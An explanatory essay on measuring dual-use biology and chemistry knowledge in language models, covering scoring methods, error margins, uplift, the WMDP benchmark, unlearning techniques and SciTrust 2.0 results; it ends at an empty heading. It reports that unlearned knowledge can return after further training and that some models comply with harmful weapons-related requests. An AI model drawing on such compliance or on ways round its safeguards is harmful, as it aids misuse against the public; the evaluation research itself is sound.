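# What tests of scientific knowledge in language models show about dual-use capability

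## What a knowledge score is and what uplift means

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, can answer questions in biology and chemistry that once required a specialist. Most of their knowledge in these fields is ordinary science, but some is dual-use, meaning that it serves legitimate research and could also help someone who intends harm. AI companies, government institutes and academic groups therefore test models for dual-use knowledge, often with factual recall benchmarks. These are fixed sets of questions with known answers, meant to test a model's knowledge rather than what it can do.

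Companies publish knowledge scores in the reports that accompany new models, and they and others cite the scores as evidence that a model could, or could not, help someone misuse biology or chemistry. This uses a model's test score to infer what a person could do with the model. Judging that inference requires some idea of how the scores are produced and what it would mean for a model to help someone in this way.

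### From a question to a score

MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* illustrates it with a question about how glucose gets into a muscle cell. Of the four options, lettered A to D, the correct one is A, through transporter proteins called GLUT4. Testers put the question and its options into a prompt, the text the model receives as input. If the prompt contains nothing else, the test is zero-shot. With MMLU, testers usually put five other questions and their answers first, which makes the test few-shot and makes the model more likely to reply with a letter.

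A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and the testers' software has to turn those probabilities into an answer to a multiple-choice question. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, compared three programs that do this. The benchmark's original code picks the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D. Stanford's HELM has the model write out its answer and checks whether that is the right letter. The Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, at that time picked the option whose full text was most probable. On the same questions, LLaMA-65B, an early Meta model, scored 63.6% with the original code, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with the Harness. Falcon-40B, a competing model, scored lower than LLaMA-65B with HELM but higher with the Harness. Those models are long out of date and the Harness has since changed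 its method, but two scores reported for the same benchmark still may not be comparable.

The programs also differ when the model produces no usable answer, such as when its most probable next token is a stray word or the first word of a refusal. The original code still gives the model the point if the correct letter is the most probable of the four, while HELM records an error. When the software grades written text, a refusal therefore looks the same as a wrong answer unless the testers count refusals separately. If a model refuses 20 questions out of 100 and gets 72 of the other 80 right, it scores 72% if refusals count as errors and 90% if the testers leave them out.

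No model declines to discuss glucose, but developers train models to decline some dual-use questions, so a lower score on those questions may reflect less willingness to answer rather than less knowledge. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state which safeguards were active and how far refusals affected the results. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on the tests built by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Cai (2025) says that models, "at least those that don't refuse", match the median human expert on certain biology tasks.

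The last step is to score each correct answer as 1 and anything else as 0, then average the scores over all questions to get the accuracy. All questions normally count equally, whether they are about glucose or a rare enzyme.

### Answer formats

Multiple choice is popular because a program can grade it without judgement. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found multiple choice in about 40% of them. But the options themselves contain clues to the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone, with the question removed. It scored 39% on MMLU, where random guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where guessing gives 10%. A model that sees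 the question may not use these clues, but its score doesn't show whether it did. Some test writers instead use multiple-response questions, where the model must select every true statement and no false one.

Short-answer tests remove the options. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, accuracy fell by over 20% when the models had to produce the answer themselves. Free-text answers are harder to grade, because a program that compares strings would accept "GLUT4" and reject "the GLUT4 transporter". Many multiple-choice questions also stop working without their options. For example, "by facilitated diffusion" is a good answer to the glucose question but matches nothing in the answer key. Chandak and colleagues dropped more than half of the questions because they weren't specific enough to stand alone.

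A second language model can do the grading, and whether it has the reference answer matters more than its size. A grader with the reference answer only has to check that the reply means the same thing, instead of judging correctness unaided. Chandak and colleagues measured how well each method agreed with the truth on mathematics problems whose answers software can verify, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 as a grader with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. Multiple-choice versions of the problems scored 0.26. On the science questions, unaided graders erred mostly by accepting wrong answers, and this accounted for over 80% of the strongest graders' errors.

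### Guessing and sampling error

Some multiple-choice points come from luck, and a standard correction removes them. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *c* of the questions and picks at random among *k* options on the rest. Its accuracy will be p = c + (1 − c)/k, and solving for *c* gives

c = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Correcting for guessing turns an accuracy of 80% into 73% (0.55/0.75) with four options and 78% with ten. A score of 25% on four-choice questions, which random guessing would yield on average, becomes zero. The correction is rough, since a test-taker who can rule out two options guesses better than at random. If a model could get 39% on MMLU from the answer options alone, the proper floor would be 39%, and the same 80% would become 67%.

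Then there is the luck of which questions ended up in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from a much larger pool that the authors could have written. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy on the whole pool, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where *n* is the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors either way. For 80% on 1,273 questions the standard error is 1.1 points, so the interval is about 2.2 points either way. On 100 questions it is about 7.8, and the model's accuracy on the larger pool could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%.

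The margin of error is larger for a comparison between two models than for a single score. If two models each score around 80% on separate sets of 100 questions, their scores must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different at the usual threshold. The required gap is smaller when both models answer the same questions, because the analyst can compare them question by question. It is larger when questions come in related groups, such as several on one passage. On one reading test, Miller found a standard error three times what the simple formula gives. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such calculations, reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant.

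### What the questions measure

A narrow error margin only means that the model would do about as well on more questions of the same kind. It doesn't establish construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users take it to measure. Psychologists developed this idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. MMLU's biology questions are a reasonable measure of textbook biology, but we would need separate evidence to use them as a measure of how useful a model is at a laboratory bench. Only about half of the benchmarks in the 2025 review came with any argument for their validity.

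Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, raises scores. A model that has memorised "A" for the glucose question may not be able to answer it when it is worded differently. Scores also depend on elicitation, the prompts, tools and settings used to draw out a model's best performance. A capable model can score poorly if the prompt is clumsy or it has too little room to work through a problem. A low score can reflect missing knowledge, poor elicitation or refusals, and McCaslin and colleagues complain that published reports often leave readers unable to tell which.

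Some questions test recall of a single fact, and others require reasoning from several. The glucose question tests recall, while diagnosing a newborn who has bluish skin, poorly supplied lungs and a heart of normal size requires weighing possibilities. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on expert labels to sort the questions of 11 biomedical benchmarks. Only 32.8% relied mainly on reasoning. That share is approximate, because the classifier agreed with a medical expert a little over 80% of the time, but the average score on such a collection mostly measures recall. It can also overstate how well a model reasons. The medical model HuatuoGPT-o1, for example, got 56.9% on the knowledge questions and 44.8% on the reasoning ones. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more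 than 190 benchmarks, describes test writers moving from static exams towards tests of research processes, probably in part because many of the exams are near saturation, meaning that most current models score too high for a benchmark to separate them.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have, which usually include the internet. Anyone with a search engine can find out about GLUT4 in a minute, so a model that answers the glucose question correctly every time offers almost no uplift on it.

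Researchers express uplift as a difference or as a ratio, and the two can rank the same results in opposite orders. Suppose 20% of novices (people with little or no laboratory experience in the field) complete a task using the internet, and 30% complete it using the internet and a model. The difference is 10 points and the ratio is 1.5. On a harder task the figures might be 1% and 4%, a difference of only 3 points but a ratio of 4. A small starting figure inflates the ratio, and a starting figure of zero leaves it undefined. The table of earlier studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) mixes ratios with tests of differences, so readers cannot simply rank the studies. Most of this difficulty would disappear if developers published the scores of people alone, of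 the model alone and of the two together, along with ratios and confidence intervals, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends.

Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute ties it to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. In its rare uses of the term, OpenAI meant the change in performance from one model version to the next, which involves no human user. The same paper offers a template for reporting a result, which states how much access to a particular AI changed a particular human outcome, in which population and on which task, compared with what alternative, and over what period.

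A recall score leaves most of that template blank. A result such as "The model answered 80% of 1,273 questions correctly" includes no information about people who used the model or people who went without it. Many reports add the scores of human experts on the same questions, but this compares a model with a person, whereas uplift compares a person who has the model with a similar person who doesn't.

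### From a correct answer to a result

For knowledge inside a model to change what somebody achieves in the world, four things have to happen:

1. The model knows the answer.
2. The user gets the answer out, which takes a question containing the relevant facts and a model willing to reply.
3. The user understands the answer and can tell it from any wrong ones that came with it.
4. The user can carry it out.

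*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that followed the first three links on a harmless subject. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults everyday medical scenarios and asked which conditions might explain the symptoms. Some participants consulted one of three models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search. Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When participants consulted the models, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, and participants included one in their final answer less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so the uplift on this measure was negative.

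The transcripts partly show how knowledge was lost between the models and the participants. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information. About a third of the conditions the models mentioned were correct, and the participants' final lists were barely more accurate. The models' exam scores did not predict these problems. Bean and colleagues tested the same models on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, matched to the scenarios, and in several cases a model scored above 80% where its users scored below 20%.

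The models in that trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and newer ones may be better at getting the facts from people. Participants also had a short task and little at stake, unlike someone determined to succeed. The trial shows that much of what a model knows can be lost when people use it, but it doesn't measure how much would be lost in biology or with current models.

It also assessed only written answers. In a laboratory, the fourth link depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing and seldom write down. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that an AI system gave volunteers invented details about the equipment in front of them, and they became badly confused. The paper recommends measuring success at several points along a task, because a single pass or fail at the end cannot show where people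 got stuck. The links can also affect one another. For example, a model that is good at diagnosing failed experiments might make up for some of the user's missing experience.

If all four links are necessary, low and high scores differ in how much they show. McCaslin and colleagues give a made-up example of a multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting, on which human novices score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, provided that the testers drew out its best performance. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, so the model needs further testing. Developers and their critics nonetheless cite both high and low scores in arguments about what a model's users could do. Whether the scores support those arguments depends on which of the four links a recall score gives evidence about.

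## WMDP: a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) tests the first of those links, whether a model can recall the correct answer, on subjects close to weapons development. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Developers report WMDP scores as a measure of dual-use knowledge, and researchers use the benchmark to check whether a safeguard has removed that knowledge from a model.

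The test came out in March 2024. In October 2023, a White House executive order had called for an investigation of whether AI could help malicious actors develop biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, and AI companies and governments were building tests for this. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, objected that these tests were private and covered only a few narrow scenarios, which left outside researchers without a common way to test safeguards. According to the Center for AI Safety's announcement, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, the centre and the data company Scale AI brought together more than twenty universities, consultants and companies to write a public test. SecureBio took part, and the work cost over $200,000.

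More than half of the questions, 1,987, are about cybersecurity. Biology has 1,273 and chemistry 408, so an average over the whole benchmark would mostly reflect a model's knowledge of cybersecurity. The biology questions cover six areas, including virology, the history of bioweapons, and viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells in gene therapy). Some subgroups in chemistry and cybersecurity have 20 questions or fewer, too few for a meaningful score of their own.

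### Questions near the hazard

The best questions for a public test of hazardous knowledge would themselves be hazardous if published with their answers. To avoid this, Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels. The lowest is general science, such as what mitochondria do, and the highest includes things like instructions for making a weapon. WMDP's questions all come from the middle level, and test knowledge that is a precursor to hazardous knowledge, closely related to it, or a component of it.

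Academics and technical consultants began with threat models, descriptions of how an attacker might proceed and where a language model might help. They then wrote questions that an attacker might run into, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The writers favoured knowledge with mainly offensive uses because the benchmark was meant to guide the removal of knowledge from models, and removing defensive knowledge, such as biosafety rules, could do harm.

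Experts then flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team dropped it immediately. Two further experts reviewed every biology and chemistry question for the same purpose, and lawyers helped check the whole set against US export controls. This makes the benchmark safer to publish, but it also removes the questions that would be most informative about misuse. Li and colleagues note that some of the more applied biology topics consist mainly of information that a person with little skill can easily find online. A model that answers questions on those topics correctly therefore offers little uplift on them.

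The first release had 4,157 questions, 489 more than the published version. Li and colleagues don't explain the reduction. Removing sensitive items was probably not the reason, since the launch post already describes them as excluded. Some charts in the paper still use the first release, and scores from the two versions may not be exactly comparable.

### From nearby knowledge to hazardous knowledge

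Calling WMDP a proxy implies that a model's accuracy on its questions is a good guide to its accuracy on questions too hazardous to publish. Li and colleagues argue that a low-scoring model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but that a high-scoring model isn't necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

WMDP's developers used 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to test whether the public questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They gave both sets to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, before and after applying a procedure meant to remove such knowledge. The model's accuracy on the public biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, and its accuracy on the private questions was similar both times. They concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy.

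WMDP is one of the few benchmarks with any evidence of this kind, but the evidence is limited. It comes from one small model in two states, which gives only two data points, and with 122 questions the margin of error is more than 8 points either way. The private questions also came from the same writing process as the public ones, so they may well share the same quirks. At most, the result supports generalizing from public questions to more sensitive questions of the same type.

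The matching fall in accuracy after the procedure is also limited evidence that the public questions are a proxy for the private ones. The procedure also lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of random guessing. Li and colleagues describe this as the loss of introductory virology. If the procedure removes knowledge of a whole area of biology, accuracy on the private questions will fall too, and MMLU's virology questions would have counted as a "proxy" just as well by this part of the test.

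WMDP may also add little to an ordinary science exam. Li and colleagues tested four unaltered models, which ranked in the same order on WMDP's biology questions, MMLU's college biology questions and MMLU as a whole. From weakest to strongest, they were Zephyr-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Yi-34B and GPT-4. We would expect this if WMDP mostly measured general knowledge, though four models are too few to show that it does. A much stronger test of the proxy claim would compare many unaltered models on both the public and the private questions, controlling for general knowledge.

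Li and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They drew many of the biology questions from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model may have memorised a fact without understanding it. Multiple-choice questions can miss dangers that appear only when a model works through a longer task. They also don't show whether a model would pass its knowledge on to a user in a helpful form, which is the second link in the chain. Finally, the questions are not updated as threats change.

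The WMDP paper also responds to an objection to testing knowledge at all, which is that the real obstacle to making a biological weapon is getting materials and equipment. It argues that laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken that obstacle, that some kinds of knowledge help people get around it, and that knowing about more dangerous agents raises the expected damage even if the obstacle remains. These are reasons to care about knowledge, but they don't establish how much it matters compared with everything else an attacker would need. For policy, the paper proposes only that a model scoring above some threshold could be singled out for closer examination, for instance by biosecurity experts who try to misuse it.

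### Answering without the question

As with MMLU, the options alone often give away the answers to WMDP's biology questions. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of them right, against 25% for random guessing. They also gave three open models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. The three models had 405 correct answers in common, or 31.81% of the set. Independent random guessing would have produced about 20.

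One possible explanation is contamination, since a model that had memorised the benchmark might recognise the options. O'Brien and colleagues chose Llama 3.3 partly to rule this out, because its training data reportedly end in December 2023, before WMDP's release. It did best of the three models. Some of the success may reflect real knowledge of biology, which can sometimes allow a model to identify the only true statement among four, although this is easier than answering the question.

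These clues affect how we should read the scores. In 2024 GPT-4 got 82.2% of the biology questions right and Zephyr-7B got 63.7%. The standard correction for guessing lowers these scores to 76% and 52%. If the models chose the longest option whenever they didn't know the answer, the correction should assume that 46% of guesses are right, which lowers the scores to 67% and 33%. Nobody knows how often the models did this, but correcting for it lowers the weaker model's score much more.

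O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the biology test. One leaves out the 405 guessable questions and keeps the other 868. A model they had trained without safeguards scored 73.33% on the guessable questions and 43.20% on the rest. The other version presents each question with one option at a time, and software picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length. They had to drop 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, which left 1,076. These checks covered only biology, so they don't show whether the chemistry and cybersecurity questions have the same weakness.

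### Removing knowledge from a model

WMDP's second use is to measure unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. Users keep finding ways past the refusals that developers train into their models, but getting past a refusal wouldn't give them knowledge that the model no longer had.

The method that Li and colleagues propose, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They continue the model's training on two kinds of text, one related to the hazardous topics and one ordinary (Wikipedia articles), so as to make the following quantity as small as possible:

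L = ‖A_new(hazardous) − s·u‖² + α·‖A_new(ordinary) − A_old(ordinary)‖²

Here A_old and A_new are the activations at one layer of the model before and after the change, and each term is an average over the tokens of the text. The direction *u* is fixed and random, *s* is a scaling factor, and α is the weight of the second term. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a meaningless value, which later layers can't easily use. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values.

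RMU reduced Yi-34B's accuracy on the biology questions from 75.3% to 30.7%, while its accuracy on MMLU fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. The training texts didn't include WMDP's questions, but they included the papers on which the biology questions were based, so the benchmark is a rather favourable test of the method. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

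A model's WMDP score can fall simply because the model is broken. SCRUB, an earlier unlearning method, lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score to 43.8%, but it also lowered the model's score on a test of conversation from 7.33 to 1.43. Researchers therefore report WMDP scores alongside scores on tests of general ability, which should stay the same.

It is harder to tell whether RMU removes the knowledge or only stops the model from using it. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the right answers from the altered models' activations, and it did only slightly better than chance. But when they trained an altered model further on cybersecurity text, its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions came back. They concede that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it. The launch post, which describes an earlier version of the method, claimed that unlearning removes hazardous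 knowledge "from the model altogether".

Training on cybersecurity text might have retaught the model the material. O'Brien and colleagues report a clearer result for Circuit Breaking, a related method that also disrupts a model's activations. Further training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology soon restored the model's biology scores. Those articles could hardly have taught it virology, so it must have still had the knowledge when its low score suggested otherwise.

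They compared this with models that had never learned the material, which they trained from scratch after filtering documents on dual-use biology out of the training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Unrelated training didn't raise the filtered models' scores, and they also held up well under long training on related scientific papers. On the full set of biology questions, the model with the strictest filter scored 39.91%, against 52.79% for the unfiltered model. Much of that 39.91% probably came from clues in the options rather than from knowledge that got past the filter, because the filtered models did no better than chance when they couldn't compare the options.

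O'Brien and colleagues found that even when filtered models really didn't know an answer, they could use a supplied passage that contained it, as they might if they had a search tool. This weakens the argument that a model with a low score can't help. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the uplift would probably be limited, because people could run the same search themselves. That seems right for someone who understands the results, but less clearly so for a novice who needs a model to explain them.

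### Scores from 2024 to 2026

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has published WMDP scores for several generations of its models. The table sets them beside the 2024 results from Li and colleagues. The figures for Grok come from xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026); the last of these also supplies Grok 4.5's cybersecurity score.

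| Model | Date of results | Biology (%) | Chemistry (%) | Cybersecurity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 2024 | 63.7 | 45.8 | 44.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2024 | 74.8 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
| Yi-34B | 2024 | 75.3 | 58.6 | 49.7 |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 82.2 | 64.7 | 55.3 |
| Grok 4 (developer interface) | August 2025 | 87 | 83 | 79 |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 90.9 | 87.3 | 83.2 |
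| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 90.0 | 85.3 | 90.1 |

Grok 4.6 is no longer the newest model in the series: Cursor, a coding-tool company that works with xAI, now offers Grok 4.7.

Comparisons across the table are rough, because testers can run WMDP in different ways. Li and colleagues used zero-shot prompts and took the most probable letter, as MMLU's original code does. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes a version, Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, that has the model write out its answer, so refusals could lower the score. xAI ran its tests without its usual safeguards, so there should have been few refusals.

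The benchmark is close to saturation on biology. With 1,273 questions, a score of about 90% has a margin of error of 1.6 points either way, so the last three Grok models are indistinguishable. The cybersecurity scores went from 91% to 83.2% and back to 90.1% within a few months, and sampling error can't explain swings of that size on 1,987 questions. Yet xAI reports nearly the same score for Grok 4.5 (79.0%) and Grok 4.6 (79.7%) on CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce known software vulnerabilities. A difference in training or in how xAI ran the test seems a more likely explanation than a real loss and recovery of knowledge.

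The Grok 4.20 card lists human baselines of 61% for biology and 43% for chemistry, both far below the model's scores. xAI cautions that such baselines probably understate experts' performance in their own specialities. The biology baseline is only about 6 points above what Llama 3.3 scored without seeing the questions, so beating it is a modest achievement.

Li and colleagues most trusted the inference that a model with a low score lacks dangerous knowledge, which is also of little use when models score high. None of their four models reached 85% on biology, but every Grok model in the table did. An 85% threshold for closer examination would therefore no longer help anyone decide which Grok models to examine.

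xAI's own reading of the scores has varied. In the Grok 4 card, xAI described the model's biology capabilities as expert-level, while noting that a high score on tests of dual-use knowledge indicates greater capability and not necessarily greater risk. It added filters for requests related to biological and chemical weapons. A year later, with slightly higher WMDP scores, xAI described Grok 4.5's dual-use knowledge as below its safety threshold and took this to indicate "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". That judgement covers several tests together. A high recall score can't support it, so any support would have to come from the other tests on the card, such as those on troubleshooting laboratory work.

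## SciTrust 2.0: science-tuned and general models on the same questions

Developers such as xAI use WMDP to assess their own models. Researchers also use it to compare models, and some treat the lower-scoring model as safer. Herron, Yin and Wang took this approach in *SciTrust 2.0* (October 2025). They work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory, and wanted to know how far scientists can trust language models in research. They gave the same tests to four science-tuned models (trained mainly or additionally on scientific text) and three general ones.

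SciTrust 2.0 tested factual knowledge, logic, resistance to altered wording, safety and research ethics, and the general models did better than the science-tuned ones on most of the tests. The study is relevant to dual-use knowledge mainly because it includes both WMDP and a test of compliance with harmful requests, so each model's knowledge can be compared with its compliance.

### The seven models

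The science-tuned models differ in size and training. Meta trained Galactica-120B, which has 120 billion parameters, on scientific papers, textbooks and online forums. FORGE-L, Oak Ridge's own model, has 25.6 billion parameters and was trained on more than 200 million scientific articles. SciGLM-6B had additional training on physics, chemistry and mathematics problems. Darwin1.5-7B is LLaMA-7B, an early general model from Meta, with further training on materials science and chemistry. Herron and colleagues cite papers from 2022 for Galactica, 2023 for FORGE and the Darwin series, and 2024 for SciGLM.

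The general models all came out between February and April 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini reasons at length before it answers. According to Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 can answer at once or spend more time on harder questions. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published its model's size. Meta's Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token.

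Newer models have overtaken all seven models. OpenAI (2025) has since removed o4-mini from ChatGPT, and Meta's *Llama 4* page now lists a newer family called Muse. The scores are little evidence of what current models know, but how people interpret them is still of interest.

### The scores

The table gives accuracy on SciQ, a set of fairly easy four-option science questions, and on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions. Where a cell has two figures, the first is the zero-shot score and the second is the score after two worked examples. Herron and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude only zero-shot, and only once because of the cost. They ran the other models four times and averaged the results. The last column shows how often each model complied with requests for harmful content about chemical and biological weapons or drugs.

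| Model | Parameters (billions) | SciQ (%) | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP chemistry (%) | Complied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | undisclosed | 97.05 | 87.35 | 72.06 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | undisclosed | 98.30 | 83.74 | 69.36 | 3.57 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 31.36 / 96.73 | 65.67 / 81.57 | 49.75 / 65.72 | 14.29 |
| Galactica-120B | 120 | 85.41 / 79.72 | 62.80 / 62.95 | 44.93 / 40.75 | 56.25 |
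| SciGLM-6B | 6 | 86.86 / 89.37 | 47.90 / 61.41 | 38.73 / 43.41 | 91.96 |
| Darwin1.5-7B | 7 | 17.03 / 64.42 | 37.45 / 42.54 | 15.99 / 27.04 | 14.29 |
| FORGE-L | 25.6 | 14.89 / 26.15 | 11.65 / 26.91 | 13.08 / 24.16 | 69.64 |

Herron and colleagues also used harder general tests, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU's college subjects, but some of their figures for Darwin1.5 and Galactica look as if they are in the wrong columns. Darwin1.5 is listed at 54.26% on GPQA Diamond, well ahead of Claude, but at 12.63% when given two examples first. MMLU's college chemistry test has 100 questions, so an average over four complete runs should end in .00, .25, .50 or .75. The other models' zero-shot scores do, but Darwin1.5's is 32.44% and Galactica's is 64.62%. These figures are best ignored until someone checks them.

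### Scores below chance

FORGE scored 11.65% on biology, less than half of the 25% that random guessing would average if it always named one of the four letters. On 1,273 questions, the standard error of a guesser's score is about 1.2 points, so FORGE's score is 11 standard errors below that average, which is too far for bad luck to explain.

A likely explanation is that FORGE often didn't produce an answer that the software could recognise. Suppose the software can read a share *r* of a model's replies, the model is right on a share *a* of those, and every unreadable reply counts as an error. The score is then

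p = r × a

If FORGE was guessing whenever it gave a readable answer, *a* is 25% and *r* is 47%. But a model that gave readable answers only 19% of the time and got 60% of those right would get almost the same score. The score alone doesn't show whether a model knows no biology or knows a fair amount but answers in the wrong form.

The method Li and colleagues used for WMDP avoids this problem because it always takes the most probable of the four letters as the answer, so a model that knew nothing would score about 25%. Scores as low as FORGE's therefore suggest that the Oak Ridge team's software searched the text the models wrote for an answer.

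Llama 4 Scout's scores are the clearest evidence that format matters. Its accuracy on SciQ rose from 31.36% with no worked examples to 96.73% with two, and its accuracy on ARC-C, another set of science questions, rose from 40.09% to 93.17%. Two examples can't supply the answers to a whole exam, so Scout must already have been able to answer most of the questions. The examples could, however, show the expected reply format. If Scout's real accuracy on SciQ was 96.73% both times, the scoring software could read only about a third of its replies when it had no examples.

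The same thing seems to have happened, to a lesser degree, on WMDP. Two examples in the prompt raised Scout's biology score by 16 points and its cybersecurity score by 32, from 30.60% to 62.65%. SciGLM's biology score rose from 47.90% to 61.41%, which nearly closed its gap with Galactica. Much of the zero-shot gap between those two models may exist because Galactica is better at answering with a letter, not because it knows much more dual-use biology.

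Other testers have corrected for this problem. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes WMDP tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a larger model from the same family as Scout. Maverick sometimes formatted its multiple-choice answers badly. Meta's testers treated this as an artefact of the test and had another language model extract the final answer before scoring. Maverick got 86.4% on biology and 76.5% on chemistry.

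The answer format doesn't fully explain FORGE's low scores, because giving it two examples only raised it to the level of guessing. Its 26.91% on biology is within sampling error of the 25% expected by chance. The model may have learned very little biology, or it may be unable to connect what it learned to a lettered option.

The study's open-ended questions provide some evidence for the second explanation. Herron and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write questions from scientific review articles and grade the answers from 0 to 1. By GPT-4o's grading, FORGE wrote the best biology answers of the four science-tuned models, although it had done worst on WMDP's biology questions. It averaged 0.48, while the other three scored between 0.30 and 0.33 and o4-mini scored 0.94.

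A language model can be a lenient grader, and FORGE's answers may have been more fluent than accurate. Lynx, a model trained to detect false statements, was given the correct answers and flagged 83.04% of FORGE's biology answers. But it also flagged 82.20% of Claude's, so it may have been flagging any detail that wasn't in the reference answer. FORGE probably has more knowledge of biology than its score of 11.65% suggests, but these tests can't show how much more.

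### Stronger models, weaker scores

Poor elicitation probably also lowered the general models' scores. On GPQA Diamond, Herron and colleagues report a zero-shot score of 37.90% for Scout, while Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* gives Meta's own zero-shot figure as 57.2%. Herron and colleagues report 41.41% for Claude, while *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet Unified Reasoning Model Before OpenAI*, from the technology news site Beebom, gives 78.2% with extended thinking. For o4-mini, the study reports 74.24% and a Beebom launch report gives 81.4%.

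Developers have an incentive to present their models at their best, and the o4-mini gap could be partly chance on a test of 198 questions, but Claude's 37-point gap is too large for chance to explain. Herron and colleagues don't say whether they turned on extended thinking, and the score suggests they didn't. WMDP's recall questions need less reasoning than GPQA's questions, so the effect on WMDP was probably smaller. Still, the WMDP scores are better read as a minimum for what each model knows than as a measurement of it.

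### A lead of eleven questions

On WMDP's chemistry questions, o4-mini got 72.06% and Claude 69.36%. With 408 questions, that is 294 correct answers against 283.

If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.7206 × 0.2794/408 + 0.6936 × 0.3064/408) ≈ 3.2 points

The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 6.2 points, so o4-mini's 2.7-point lead is well within sampling error. The true difference on a larger pool of similar questions could plausibly be anything from 9 points in o4-mini's favour to 3.5 in Claude's. Meta's report gives margins of 4.2 to 4.6 points for each model's chemistry score, which agrees with this calculation.

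Both models answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison could detect a smaller difference, but this one would probably still not be significant. A standard test for paired answers squares the difference in correct answers and divides by the number of questions that exactly one model got right. With a difference of 11, the result is significant only if there are 31 or fewer such questions. Claude missed 125 questions and o4-mini missed 114, so for significance, at least 104 of the questions they missed would have to be the same.

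The biology lead is firmer, at 3.6 points on 1,273 questions with a margin of error of about 2.7 points. But a statistically significant gap only shows that the models would differ again under the same conditions. If Claude refused some questions or had no chance to reason, it would score lower on a larger test too, and that would not show that it knows less.

### Knowledge and compliance

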